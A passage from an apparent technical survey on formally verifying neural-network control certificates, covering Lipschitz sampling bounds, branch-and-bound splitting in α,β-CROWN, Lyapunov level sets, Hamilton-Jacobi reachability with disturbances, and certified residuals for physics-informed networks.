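Because of the square, the bound on the second derivatives grows faster with depth than the bound on the gradient. If every layer has L = 2 and the same curvature constant M = k, each new layer doubles the gradient bound but more than quadruples the second-derivative bound, which is k, 6k, 28k and 120k after one, two, three and four layers.

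If every layer has L = 1, the same rule gives k, 2k, 3k and 4k. The bound then grows linearly with depth, which is why networks with built-in Lipschitz limits suit the method well. Such a network keeps the norm of each layer at or below 1 throughout training, for example by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, and multiplies the output by a fixed constant. With tanh activations k is at most 0.77, so ten layers have a curvature bound of 7.7 before that final scaling.

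Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, build both the Lyapunov function and the controller from networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. They point out that the limit excludes no Lyapunov function in principle on a bounded region, because multiplying V by a small positive constant leaves it valid. The proof becomes easier because the curvature bounds are tighter, not because of the scaling, which shrinks the margin and L by the same factor. They acknowledge that these networks are less expressive than ordinary ones.

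Wei and colleagues also go beyond plain sampling. They use bounds on third derivatives for Taylor expansions of the Lyapunov conditions, since they found methods based on values or first derivatives alone typically too conservative. The running example shows how an extra derivative can help. Expanding q around a sample c gives

q(x) ≥ q(c) − |q′(c)|·r − ½Br²,

where B bounds |q″|. Here q″ = −N″ − xN‴, and |tanh‴| ≤ 2, so B = 1.54 + 4 = 5.54. At c = 0 the slope of q is zero, and the expansion proves the condition out to a distance of 0.43, compared with 0.34 for the Lipschitz constant alone. Further out it does worse, because the r² term takes over.

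*Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) computes bounds of three orders at each sample and keeps the tightest. The highest-order bound uses the network's value, gradient and Hessian at the sample, plus a global bound on how fast the Hessian can change. The paper tests this method on a six-variable quadrotor with a tanh controller, bounding the states the quadrotor can reach over ten time steps, and compares it with a method that uses the local gradient and a bound on the second derivatives.

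| Tolerance | Method | Boxes examined | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Gradient and curvature bound | 908,000 | 320 |
| 0.01 | With the Hessian | 120,000 | 109 |
| 0.001 | Gradient and curvature bound | 1,613,000 | 555 |
| 0.001 | With the Hessian | 435,000 | 531 |

At the finer tolerance, using the Hessian cuts the number of boxes by almost three quarters but saves hardly any time, because each box takes about three and a half times as long. The code ran on a CPU, so the tradeoff might be different on a GPU. The task was also simpler than certifying a derivative condition. The dynamics were linear and in discrete time, so the proof needed only the range of the network's output. Bounding q in the same way would require one more derivative of the network.

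### Control certificates proved from samples

Several methods build the sampling condition into training. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020) covers systems that combine continuous motion with sudden jumps. For the continuous part, it requires a positive margin at each sampled state and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the derivative expression near that state. With deep networks, the training problem is nonconvex, so the method replaces the constraints with penalties, and the constraints must be checked after training.

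*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (2021) works in discrete time and chooses the grid before the network. With a grid spacing τ and a required decrease of δ at each sample, the Lipschitz constant of V must not exceed

δ / (τ(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)),

where L_f and L_π are the constants of the dynamics and the controller. A penalty in training pushes V below this threshold. (The printed penalty subtracts in the wrong order and would punish constants that are too small. It should be positive when the constant of V exceeds the threshold.) *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) similarly replaces an infinite set of states by a grid with stricter conditions.

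The strongest reason to use a Lipschitz constant is that the dynamics f may be a black box, such as a simulator or a physical machine, with no computation graph for bound propagation to use. In *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025) describe an earlier method that needed 9 million evenly spaced samples for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables. By sampling more densely only where the proof fails, they certified two- and three-variable systems with a few thousand samples, in the best case under 0.01% of the earlier method's number. To guarantee that their search ends, they choose candidate functions that make learning a convex problem, which is not possible with ordinary neural networks.

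A black box doesn't rule out bound propagation for the other half of the product. The certificate h is still known at every state, so only f has to be extrapolated from a sample c:

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ ∇h(x)·f(c) − ‖∇h(x)‖·K·‖x − c‖.

The right-hand side no longer contains the network's second derivatives, and a verifier can bound it over a box with the methods of the previous sections. In the running example, suppose we know only f's Lipschitz constant, K = 1. One measurement at x = 0 then bounds f within [−0.5, 0.5] on the central box. This is f's exact range there, so the earlier proof still works with a margin of 0.064. Measurements at x = ±0.75 let us verify the two outer boxes in the same way.

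The remaining question is where K comes from. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes that a valid constant is known and refers to methods for estimating it from data. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) also uses Lipschitz continuity of the unknown dynamics, in its case to avoid verification after training. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) suggests estimating the constant by fitting an extreme-value distribution to observed slopes.

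A Lipschitz constant estimated from samples can be smaller than the true one, so it is not a bound. On the grid of 201 states, h̃ has the same margins as h, so comparing neighbouring samples would give a constant of about 0.56 for h̃, even though its margin can change 3,500 times as fast. A proof that uses an estimated constant therefore has the same weakness as testing. A constant derived from physical limits, such as the largest force a motor can produce, is much safer.

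Some systems allow a proof without a Lipschitz constant. If the conditions are monotone in the state, the worst state in each cell of a partition is at one of the cell's extreme corners, so *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) checks only those corners. But few mechanical systems are monotone in this sense, because a system that oscillates cannot be.

For a smooth network with known dynamics, neither advantage applies unless the network's layers have built-in limits. Without those limits, the Lipschitz proof needs bounds on one more derivative than bound propagation does, and the number of samples needed to cover the region grows as (L/m)ⁿ, where m is the smallest margin. A Lyapunov function's margin falls to zero at the equilibrium, so no finite set of samples can cover the whole region, and the proof has to leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, as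 Hsieh and colleagues do.

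## How does splitting the state space complete the proof?

Most of the looseness in the bound on q shrinks with the box, so a verifier that can't complete the proof on a large box can usually do so by splitting the box and bounding q on each piece.

### The branch-and-bound loop

The method in the tutorial by Li and colleagues keeps a list of open boxes, which at the start contains only the full region, and repeats four steps:

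1. Take a batch of open boxes and bound q on all of them in parallel.
2. Discard every box on which the bound proves the condition.
3. Search the remaining boxes for a counterexample, and stop if the search finds one.
4. Split each remaining box in two and put both halves on the list.

The proof is complete when the list is empty. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once because every box goes through the same matrix operations. α,β-CROWN starts this loop only if an initial counterexample search and a single bounding pass neither prove nor disprove the property over the full region. The loop can then reuse the pre-activation ranges from that bounding pass.

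The search in step 3 again uses gradient descent on q and moves any state that leaves the box back to its edge. The search is more likely to find a small violation in a small box than in the full region. Vertovec and colleagues instead use bounds to find counterexamples. They also compute a linear upper bound on q, and any state in the set h ≥ 0 where this bound is negative is a real violation.

### Seven boxes for the running example

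Interval arithmetic alone is enough to finish the running example on [−1, 1]:

| Box | h ≥ | ḣ ≥ | q ≥ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | −1.000 | −0.929 | −1.929 | split |
| [−1, 0] and [0, 1] | −0.238 | 0 | −0.238 | split |
| [−0.5, 0] and [0, 0.5] | 0.224 | 0 | 0.224 | proved |
| [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1] | −0.095 | 0.303 | 0.208 | proved |

After the first cut, at zero, interval arithmetic can show that the product of N′ and −x is nonnegative on [0, 1], because both factors are at most zero there. Only the bound on h is still too loose, and the second round of cuts tightens it enough. The verifier bounds seven boxes in all, four of which make up the final partition. In general, a run that starts from one box and makes s splits bounds 2s + 1 boxes.

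Linear relaxation needs only three boxes. On [0, 1], linear bounds on the tanh and tanh′ terms, combined with equally weighted McCormick inequalities, give q ≥ 0.058 + 0.370x. This proves the condition on that half, and the other half follows by symmetry. Linear relaxation takes more computation per box, so whether it is the better choice depends on how many splits it saves.

The strictly positive bounds also prove that ∇h is nonzero wherever h = 0, as the invariance proof requires. At those states q equals ∇h·f, which would be zero if ∇h were zero. Wang and colleagues don't verify this requirement because a tanh network almost surely satisfies it, but a strictly positive bound on q makes that argument unnecessary.

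### Where to cut

The simplest rule is to cut the longest edge of the box at its midpoint, but which edge is longest depends on the units. If an engineer changes a position from metres to centimetres, its edge becomes 100 times as long, and the verifier will cut it six or seven more times before cutting along the other variables.

α,β-CROWN can instead use the linear lower bound a·x + b that it has just computed. Across the box, this bound changes by |aᵢ|(uᵢ − ℓᵢ) in the direction of variable i, and the verifier cuts the variable for which the change is largest. A change of units has no effect on this score, since the slope falls by the same factor by which the edge grows.

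Li and colleagues often prefer this sensitivity rule but note that it does not always help. The score reflects the bound on the current box, not how much the relaxation will improve after a cut. On [−0.5, 0.5] in the running example, the McCormick inequalities with equal weights gave the constant bound q ≥ 0.064. Its slope is zero, so the score is zero, yet cutting the box at x = 0 raises the bound to 0.367. If x were one of several state variables, the rule would cut any variable with a nonzero slope before x.

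The position of the cut also matters. The first cut fixed the signs of both factors because the midpoint of [−1, 1] is the equilibrium. On [−0.8, 1] the midpoint is 0.1, and the piece [−0.8, 0.1] still contains both negative and positive values. Yang and colleagues changed the branching rule of α,β-CROWN to favour cuts at the equilibrium, because the Lyapunov margin is close to zero there and verification requires tighter bounds.

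A linear bound can also show which part of a box needs no further checking. On [0, 1], combining the interval bound ḣ ≥ 0 with the linear bound on h gives q ≥ 0.523 − 0.559x. This lower bound is non-negative up to x = 0.935, so the verifier could shrink the box to [0.935, 1] instead of halving it. Clip-and-Verify, an extension of α,β-CROWN, uses such linear constraints to prune boxes during verification.

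For a ReLU network, the verifier can split on neurons instead, as β-CROWN does. This tightens the bounds on both the gradient and the output, but it does little to tighten the relaxation of nonlinear dynamics, which depends on the size of the box. Splitting the box suits control systems because they typically have a handful of state variables and networks with dozens or hundreds of neurons, and a single cut can fix the signs of many neurons at once. It would be impractical for an image classifier with thousands of inputs.

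Vertovec and colleagues divide the region into simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, instead of boxes. They argue that the barrier condition couples the state variables nonlinearly, which makes cuts along the coordinate axes less effective and a good direction hard to identify. Their method bisects each unproved simplex at the midpoint of its longest edge. These edges can run diagonally, so the pieces can follow the shape of the problem more freely. Bounding a linear function remains simple because its minimum over a simplex is always at one of the n + 1 corners.

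A disadvantage of simplices is that the standard way to divide an n-dimensional box produces n! of them, which is 2 in the plane but 720 in six dimensions. Vertovec and colleagues compare their complete method with an SMT solver, but that comparison doesn't show whether the method needs fewer pieces with simplices than with boxes.

### From a level set to a box

The barrier condition applies only where h ≥ 0, which is usually a curved region, while α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes. The remedy is to restate "if h(x) ≥ 0, then q(x) ≥ 0" as

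q(x) ≥ 0 or h(x) < 0,

and to prove this statement at every state in a box around the level set.

Extending the running example to [−3, 3] shows why the second alternative is needed. q is negative when |x| exceeds about 2.04, and it is −0.757 at x = 3, so a verifier that required q ≥ 0 everywhere would reject a valid barrier. But on [2, 3] interval arithmetic gives h ≤ −0.762, so that box passes without a bound on the gradient.

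α,β-CROWN puts q and −h into one list of outputs and bounds both in the same pass. It discards a box if either lower bound is positive. This means that one alternative has to hold on the entire box. If q ≥ 0 holds only in the left half and h < 0 only in the right half, the condition is true at every state, but the verifier still has to split. The counterexample search changes as well. A real violation must break both alternatives, so the search minimises the larger of q and −h.

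When several conditions must all hold, the verifier adds each one to the list separately and must prove them all. Any combination of "and" and "or" can be rewritten as a list of "or" statements that must all hold, so these two cases cover everything.

Wang and colleagues require the stronger condition that q ≥ 0 at every admissible state, including those where h is negative. This is harder to prove, but it makes ḣ positive where h is negative, so a system pushed slightly out of the safe set moves back towards it.

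The box also has to contain the whole set h ≥ 0. Otherwise a trajectory could leave the box while h is still positive, and the proof doesn't apply outside the box. It is enough to check that h is negative on every face of the box. In the running example, h(±1) = −0.036, so [−1, 1] passes.

### Lyapunov functions and the edge of the box

For a Lyapunov function, Li and colleagues prove the derivative condition only in a band between two levels, c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. On a box, the condition becomes

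q(x) ≥ 0 or V(x) < c₁ or V(x) > c₂.

The upper level c₂ marks the edge of the region Li and colleagues want to certify. They need the lower level c₁ because the condition usually fails at the equilibrium x*. The dynamics f are zero there, so q(x*) = −κV(x*). Their network's output passes through a sigmoid, which makes V positive everywhere, so q(x*) is negative, and no tighter bound would change that. They set c₁ slightly above V(x*) to exclude x*.

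In discrete time, Yang and colleagues ensure V(x*) = 0 by building V from absolute values. V then generally has a kink at the equilibrium, which causes difficulty in continuous time because the condition uses the gradient of V.

The simplest choice for c₂ is the highest level for which the set V ≤ c₂ lies inside the box, but this can leave out much of the region. For ẋ = −x, with V the squared distance from the origin and a box from −1 to 1 in each variable, every trajectory that starts in the box stays there and converges. However, the largest level set inside the box is a ball that fills 79% of the box in two dimensions and only 8% in six. Yang and colleagues make the same point with a two-dimensional example in discrete time. They certify the part of the level set inside the box, even if the rest extends outside it.

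Then a new way to escape appears. Consider a system that spirals slowly inwards,

ẋ₁ = −0.1x₁ + x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₁ − 0.1x₂, V = x₁² + x₂²,

on the square from −1 to 1 in both variables. V̇ equals −0.2V everywhere, so the derivative condition holds with κ = 0.2. Now take c₂ = 1.5. The state (1, 0.7) is on the right-hand edge of the square and has V = 1.49, so it belongs to the supposed region. But ẋ₁ is 0.6 there, and the trajectory leaves the square at once. In this system V goes on falling outside, but a verifier that has examined only the square can't know that.

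The proof therefore needs a second condition: wherever the set V ≤ c₂ meets a face of the box, the flow must not point outwards. On the face where xᵢ has its largest value this means fᵢ(x) ≤ 0, and on the opposite face fᵢ(x) ≥ 0. In the tutorial's form, the verifier proves on each face that

the flow does not point outwards or V(x) > c₂.

This takes less work than the main condition because it doesn't involve the gradient and each face has one dimension fewer than the box. In the spiral example, the condition on the right-hand face is x₂ ≤ 0.1, so c₂ can be at most 1.01. Letting the level set reach past the edge gains almost nothing in this example, but for ẋ = −x it extends the result to the whole box.

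When both conditions hold, a trajectory can't leave through a face of the box, because the flow there doesn't point outwards, or through the level c₂, because V is falling. Since V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt), the trajectory reaches the set V ≤ c₁ within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ units of time and then stays there. This argument doesn't establish whether the trajectory also converges to the equilibrium.

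(The theorem in the 2025 paper requires only V̇ < 0 for levels above c₁ and still concludes that trajectories arrive in finite time. As printed, this does not follow. If V̇ = −(V − c₁), for example, V approaches c₁ forever without reaching it. The tutorial's version, with V̇ ≤ −κV, is correct. A completed run of the verifier also repairs the gap, because finitely many boxes with negative upper bounds on V̇ keep V̇ below some fixed negative number.)

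To show only that trajectories never leave the set V ≤ c₁, it is enough to prove that V decreases wherever its value lies in a narrow band just above c₁. For a planar quadrotor with six state variables, Li and colleagues used the band from 0.2 to 0.2 + 10⁻⁵. The verifier can then discard most boxes using only their bounds on V, but the result no longer shows that trajectories move towards the equilibrium.

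### Moving the levels during the run

Nobody knows in advance which c₁ and c₂ will work. Even a well-trained network tends to have small violations near the ends of the band. Yang and colleagues find the largest workable level by bisection. They try a value, run the verifier, and raise or lower the value depending on the result. It takes ten runs to locate a level to within a thousandth of its initial range.

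Li and colleagues adjust both levels within a single run. After bounding a batch, the verifier takes the unproved box with the worst bound on V̇ and searches it for a counterexample. If it finds one at a state where V = v, it moves the nearer level just past v. For example, if the band runs from 0.01 to 0.9 and the counterexample has V = 0.03, the verifier raises c₁ to slightly more than 0.03, which removes the violation from the band, and continues.

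It doesn't have to revisit any box that it has already proved. There are three ways in which it can have proved a box:

- V̇ satisfies the condition on the whole box, which has nothing to do with the levels.
- V < c₁ on the whole box, which remains true when c₁ rises.
- V > c₂ on the whole box, which remains true when c₂ falls.

Since c₁ can only rise and c₂ can only fall, every earlier result remains valid. If the two levels meet, no band is left and the verifier reports failure.

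This procedure works well when the violations lie close to the ends of the band, as they should after good training. A violation in the middle shrinks the band more. For example, if the band runs from 0.01 to 0.9, a single counterexample at V = 0.5 lowers c₂ to just under 0.5. The final band also may not be the widest one free of violations, because the verifier never moves a level back.

### Where the proof stalls

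If a Lyapunov function has V(x*) = 0, then q(x*) = 0, and the loop may never finish even though the condition is true. For example, let V = x², ẋ = −x and κ = ¼, so that q = 2x² − ¼x². On the box [0, w], bounding the two terms separately gives q ≥ 0 − ¼w², which is negative, so the verifier splits the box. On the outer half, [w/2, w], it finds q ≥ ½w² − ¼w² = ¼w² and discards that half. On the inner half, it finds q ≥ −w²/16. This bound is four times closer to zero but still negative, so each round leaves a smaller copy of the original problem. Excluding the states with V < c₁ makes the splitting end after finitely many rounds.

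The number of boxes the verifier must check depends on the size of the excluded neighbourhood. Near an equilibrium, q typically grows as the square of the distance d. If the error of the bounds also shrinks as the square of the box's width, the verifier can use boxes whose width is proportional to d, and halving the excluded radius adds roughly the same number of boxes each time. If the error is only proportional to the width, the width must be proportional to d², and each halving of the radius adds about 2ⁿ times as many boxes as the halving before it, where n is the number of state variables.

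Barriers don't have this problem at an equilibrium inside the safe set, where f is also zero but q = αh, which is positive wherever h is positive. A barrier proof slows down in other places. For the Darboux system, Vertovec and colleagues found that the smallest simplices were where q or h was close to zero, and that large ones were sufficient elsewhere.

### When the loop must end

If q is at least some m > 0 on the whole box and the bounds converge to the true values as boxes shrink, the loop must finish. Suppose that on a box whose longest edge is w, the computed bound is at most Kw below the true minimum, for some constant K. Then the verifier proves every box with w < m/K. Longest-edge splitting brings all boxes below this width after finitely many cuts. The sensitivity rule alone doesn't guarantee this, because it can keep cutting along some variables and leave another long.

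If the condition allows alternatives, the relevant margin at each state is the larger of q and −h. A clearly positive margin is again enough, but the boxes may have to be smaller because a single alternative must hold throughout each box.

For ReLU networks, the bounds may not converge as the boxes shrink. If a box contains states where a neuron switches on or off, the range of that neuron's derivative stays [0, 1] however small the box becomes. The loop is guaranteed to end only if the margin is positive for every combination of neuron derivatives that the chain rule allows at those states.

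The loop can also end when the condition is false by a clear amount somewhere. Sufficiently small boxes around the worst state contain only violations, so testing any state in them produces a counterexample. Given unlimited time and an order that eventually reaches every box, the loop can therefore fail to finish on a smooth network only if the network's smallest margin is exactly zero.

Wang and colleagues stop the splitting at a minimum box size. If a box is still unproved at that size, their method treats it as a violation, even though the bound may just be too loose, and adds the box's centre to the training data.

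### How the number of boxes grows

Halving every edge of an n-dimensional box splits it into 2ⁿ smaller boxes. The running example needed pieces a quarter as long as the region. If a system with five state variables needed the same resolution along every axis, it would need 4⁵ = 1,024 boxes, and with twelve variables it would need nearly 17 million.

The number of boxes depends on the margin m as well as the dimension n. If the error of the bounds is proportional to a box's width, halving m requires halving the width, which multiplies the number of boxes by up to 2ⁿ. If the error is proportional to the square of the width, as it is for good linear relaxations of smooth functions, the number grows by a factor of only up to 2^(n/2). With six state variables, the factor is 8 instead of 64. This difference is the main reason to use more computation on each box.

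These are worst cases, because the verifier makes small boxes only where necessary. Wang and colleagues begin with boxes that extend 0.2 to either side of their centre and allow them to shrink to 0.005. Their inverted pendulum has two state variables, and covering its state space takes about 400 boxes of the initial size or about 630,000 of the smallest. Using the smallest boxes everywhere would multiply the number of boxes by 1,600 for the pendulum, but by 2.56 million for their navigation task, which has four state variables. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the memory and time their method requires still grow exponentially with the dimension.

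The counts that Vertovec and colleagues report vary just as widely. Their method examined 1,432 regions for the easiest test problem and 9,142 for the Darboux system, which had the largest network. It examined 3,026,098 regions for the cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole and is usually modelled with four state variables, even though the network was much smaller. The number of regions depends on the dynamics, the margin and the number of state variables, while network size mainly affects the work per region.

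## What changes for a Hamilton-Jacobi value function?

A Hamilton-Jacobi value function V(x, t) depends on time as well as state, because it covers a period that ends at a fixed time T. It also allows for a disturbance d, such as wind or a hostile vehicle, that pushes the system towards failure while the control u acts to keep it safe. The certificates in the earlier sections depend only on the state and include no such disturbance.

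### The condition with time and a disturbance

*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) trained neural networks to represent such functions. One of its test problems, Air3D, has a pursuer and an evader that move at the same constant speed. The three state variables are their relative position (two coordinates) and relative heading. The evader's turn rate is the control, and the pursuer's turn rate is the disturbance. Here l is the distance between the vehicles minus a collision radius. V(x, t) is the smallest value of l between times t and T when the evader steers to maximize that value and the pursuer steers to minimize it.

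The exact V solves the equation

min{∂V/∂t + H, l − V} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

where H = max over u of min over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d). H, the Hamiltonian, is the rate at which V changes through the system's motion when both sides make their best move. The term ∂V/∂t accounts for the shrinking time that remains.

A certificate only has to satisfy inequalities. If V ≤ l everywhere, then a state with V ≥ 0 is not a failure state. And if V starts positive, the controller can keep it positive until T provided that

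q(x, t) = ∂V/∂t + H + αV ≥ 0 wherever V ≥ 0.

For the verifier, time is one more state variable whose rate of change is always 1. The box gets an extra edge, [t₀, T], and the gradient gets an extra entry, ∂V/∂t. This entry needs no McCormick relaxation because it multiplies a constant. However, the extra edge increases the number of boxes. If each box has to be a quarter as long as the region in every direction, Air3D needs 256 boxes instead of 64.

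### Absolute values in the margin

Suppose both inputs enter the dynamics linearly and have symmetric limits:

ẋ = f(x) + Σⱼ gⱼ(x)uⱼ + Σₖ wₖ(x)dₖ, with |uⱼ| ≤ ūⱼ and |dₖ| ≤ d̄ₖ.

The largest value of vu for u between −ū and ū is ū|v|, and the smallest is −ū|v|. The Hamiltonian is therefore

H = ∇V·f + Σⱼ ūⱼ|∇V·gⱼ| − Σₖ d̄ₖ|∇V·wₖ|.

If the limits are not symmetric, the midpoint of the range adds a fixed term to f and the rest stays the same. In Air3D both turn rates have a limit of 3 radians per second. With p₁, p₂ and p₃ as the entries of ∇V, the evader adds 3|p₁x₂ − p₂x₁ − p₃| and the pursuer subtracts 3|p₃|. (The Hamiltonian that Bansal and Tomlin print for Air3D has both of these signs reversed and no absolute value around p₃. That contradicts their own definition, in which the control maximises.)

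Let z stand for one of the products ∇V·gⱼ or ∇V·wₖ, and suppose that z lies in [L, U] over the box. If z can't change sign, |z| is z or −z and needs no relaxation. If L < 0 < U, then

sz ≤ |z| ≤ ((U + L)z − 2UL)/(U − L)

for any slope s between −1 and 1. The lower line passes through the origin, and the upper line is the secant.

A lower bound on q requires the lower line for the control terms, which have a plus sign, and the secant for the disturbance terms, which have a minus sign. The control's line gives ū·sz, which is the contribution of the constant input sū, so tuning s amounts to choosing one input for the whole box, much as in the earlier relaxation of the maximum over vertices.

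The secant overstates the disturbance most at z = 0. For z in [−0.2, 0.6], the secant is 0.5z + 0.3, so the verifier subtracts 0.3d̄ at a state where the disturbance has no effect on V. The overstatement is at most half the width of z's range. On boxes that contain a state where z = 0, it shrinks only in proportion to the box's width, while the gaps for smooth functions shrink with the square of the width.

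Suppose a wind d with |d| ≤ 0.2 acts on the running example, so that ẋ = −x + d. On [−0.5, 0.5], N′ lies between −0.606 and 0.606, and the secant is the constant 0.606. The wind therefore lowers the earlier bound of 0.064 by 0.2 × 0.606 ≈ 0.121, to −0.057, and the result is "unknown" even though the true minimum is 0.498. Splitting the box at x = 0 solves the problem because N′ has a single sign on each half. The earlier bound on each half was 0.367, and subtracting 0.121 leaves 0.246.

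### The disturbance as an extra input

The user can avoid the disturbance's absolute values by making d an additional input with the range [−d̄, d̄] and leaving the product d·z in the margin. This works because the condition has to hold for every disturbance, and α,β-CROWN proves inequalities for every point of a box. The control can't be added to the box, because the verifier would then have to prove that every control input is safe, when one is enough.

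With well-chosen McCormick weights, the extra input gives the same bound as the secant. For z in [−0.2, 0.6] and d in [−1, 1], weights of ¾ and ¼ on the two lower inequalities cancel the terms in d and leave

dz ≥ −0.5z − 0.3.

Equal weights guarantee only the constant −0.6 and lose the link between z and the state.

Treating d as an input also works when the disturbance enters the dynamics nonlinearly, and it doesn't require deriving a formula for H. However, it adds a dimension that the verifier may have to split. If the disturbance enters linearly, a third option is to prove the condition with d fixed at each vertex of its range. This removes the absolute value without adding a dimension, but it is practical only when there are few disturbances.

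### Sine networks

DeepReach networks have three layers of 512 neurons with sine activations. The training loss contains the derivatives of V, so the network has to represent those well too. On Air3D, networks with ReLU, tanh or sigmoid activations had mean squared errors about ten times as large as those of sine networks. *Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2024) also reports that sine works better than tanh or ReLU.

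A sine neuron computes σ(y) = sin(ωy), where the frequency factor ω is fixed before training. Its derivatives are

σ′(y) = ω·cos(ωy) and σ″(y) = −ω²·sin(ωy).

The cosine is a shifted sine, so a verifier can use the same relaxation for both the network and its gradient. α,β-CROWN already supports sine and cosine.

The sine activation is hard to bound tightly because of its curvature. On a pre-activation range of width w, a secant can differ from the sine by up to ω²w²/8. For σ′ the difference can reach ω³w²/8, but σ′ itself has magnitude up to ω, so the relative error is again about ω²w²/8. Doubling ω therefore requires ranges half as wide to keep this error constant. If that means halving every edge of the boxes, Air3D needs up to 16 times as many boxes.

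Bansal and Tomlin do not state their frequency factor in the paper. Sine networks commonly use ω = 30, which gives a second derivative as large as 900, compared with 0.77 for tanh. A pre-activation range 0.21 wide then covers a full period of the sine, and the enclosing lines are hardly better than the constants −1 and 1. However, ω alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify, because sin(ω(Wx + b)) depends only on the products ωW and ωb, so smaller weights can offset a larger ω.

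Other activations might make the proof easier if they could match the sine's accuracy. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions*, looked for alternatives on problems with three and nine state variables, but their aim was better performance, not verification.

### The exact solution has no margin to spare

A drone at distance x from a wall can fly at up to 1 metre per second, and the wind can blow at up to 2. Then ẋ = u + d, where u is the drone's velocity through the air and d is the wind's velocity, and l(x) = x. In the worst case, the drone drifts toward the wall at 1 metre per second even when it flies away at full speed, so V(x, t) = x − (T − t). This gives ∂V/∂t = 1 and H = 1 − 2 = −1, which cancel, so the margin is q = αV, which is zero on the boundary V = 0.

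The same is true of any smooth exact solution wherever V < l, because the equation then requires ∂V/∂t + H = 0. A trained network has small errors in both directions, so it will almost certainly violate the condition somewhere on the boundary. DeepReach's network for Air3D misclassified only 0.43% of the volume, but even a network this accurate can be expected to fail as a certificate.

The remedy is to prove a weaker inequality and give up a little of the safe set. Suppose the verifier proves that

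V ≤ l + ε₁ and ∂V/∂t + H ≥ −ε₂

at every state and time in the region, and define

W(x, t) = V(x, t) − ε₁ − ε₂(T − t).

W has the same gradient in x as V, but its time derivative is larger by ε₂. So ∂W/∂t + H ≥ 0, and the controller can keep W from falling. Since W ≤ l, every state with W ≥ 0 is safe until T, as long as the trajectory stays in the verified region. For example, if the drone's network had learned x − 0.95(T − t), then ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = 0.05 would work, and W would be the exact solution.

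Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, prove a two-sided version. They write the equation as

∂V/∂t + min(0, H) = 0

and call the amount by which a network misses it the residual. If the residual is never larger than ε₂ in size and the error at time T is never larger than ε₁, then the network is within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of the true value function. This gives both an inner and an outer estimate of the reachable set. Their worked example is a mass on a line with a bounded force and no disturbance. For a network with one hidden layer of 16 sine neurons, the SMT solver dReal certified a total error of 0.243 in about an hour and a half. That is a large error for this problem, where the true value never falls below −0.5.

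A two-sided bound on the residual can also be impossible to make small. If the drone flies in a corridor with walls at −1 and 1, then l = 1 − |x| and, in the worst wind, V = 1 − |x| − (T − t), which has a ridge at x = 0. A smooth network close to V must have zero slope in x at its highest point, so H = 0 there, but its time derivative at that point is still about 1 at some time during the period. The residual is then about +1, however well the network is trained. A positive residual does not compromise safety, so the one-sided inequality may still be provable.

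### Certified residuals for physics-informed networks

The closest precedent for bounding such residuals comes from outside the field of control. A physics-informed network learns the solution of a partial differential equation by reducing the equation's residual at sampled points, as DeepReach does. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) bound the residual at every position and time with a method called ∂-CROWN. They also bound the errors in the initial and boundary conditions.

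Their equations contain second derivatives. One example is Burgers' equation, a simplified model of fluid flow, whose residual is

∂u/∂t + u·∂u/∂x − (0.01/π)·∂²u/∂x².

Let yₖ be a layer's pre-activations and zₖ = σ(yₖ) its outputs, and let ∂ and ∂² stand for the first and second derivatives with respect to one input. The chain rule gives

∂zₖ = σ′(yₖ)·∂yₖ
∂²zₖ = σ″(yₖ)·(∂yₖ)² + σ′(yₖ)·∂²yₖ,

where ∂yₖ = Wₖ∂zₖ₋₁ and ∂²yₖ = Wₖ∂²zₖ₋₁. ∂-CROWN follows this recursion from the input to the output. It encloses σ′ and σ″ between lines and uses McCormick inequalities for the products.

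To save time, ∂-CROWN inserts the linear bounds on yₖ that CROWN has already computed instead of running a new backward pass from every layer to the input. The work therefore grows linearly with the number of layers rather than quadratically. The gradient recursion of Vertovec and colleagues is similar but needs no additional forward pass.

∂-CROWN also chooses its splits differently from a verifier that has to answer yes or no. It first estimates the residual's true range from samples, then repeatedly splits the box whose certified bounds are furthest from that estimate. With two million splits per equation, Eiras and colleagues obtained these bounds on the squared residual of tanh networks:

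| Equation | Hidden layers | Largest of 10⁴ samples | Largest of 10⁶ samples | Certified bound | Time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 |
| Allen-Cahn | 6 × 40 | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 |
| Diffusion-sorption | 7 × 40 | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 |

In the last row, the squared residual found with a million samples is about 19,000 times the one found with ten thousand, which had made the network look excellent. The certified bound is within about 1% of the larger figure. The bounds for the first two equations are looser, at roughly six and seven times the largest sampled value.

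Eiras and colleagues name running time as a main limitation, and they measured all their times on a laptop CPU. In a comparison on Burgers' equation with 10,000 seconds per method, ∂-CROWN reached a bound of 13. The full backward pass of auto_LiRPA reached 178 because it had time for only about a seventh as many splits as ∂-CROWN, and interval arithmetic reached 2,780 despite making far more splits. The ranking could be different on a GPU, which can run many backward passes at once.

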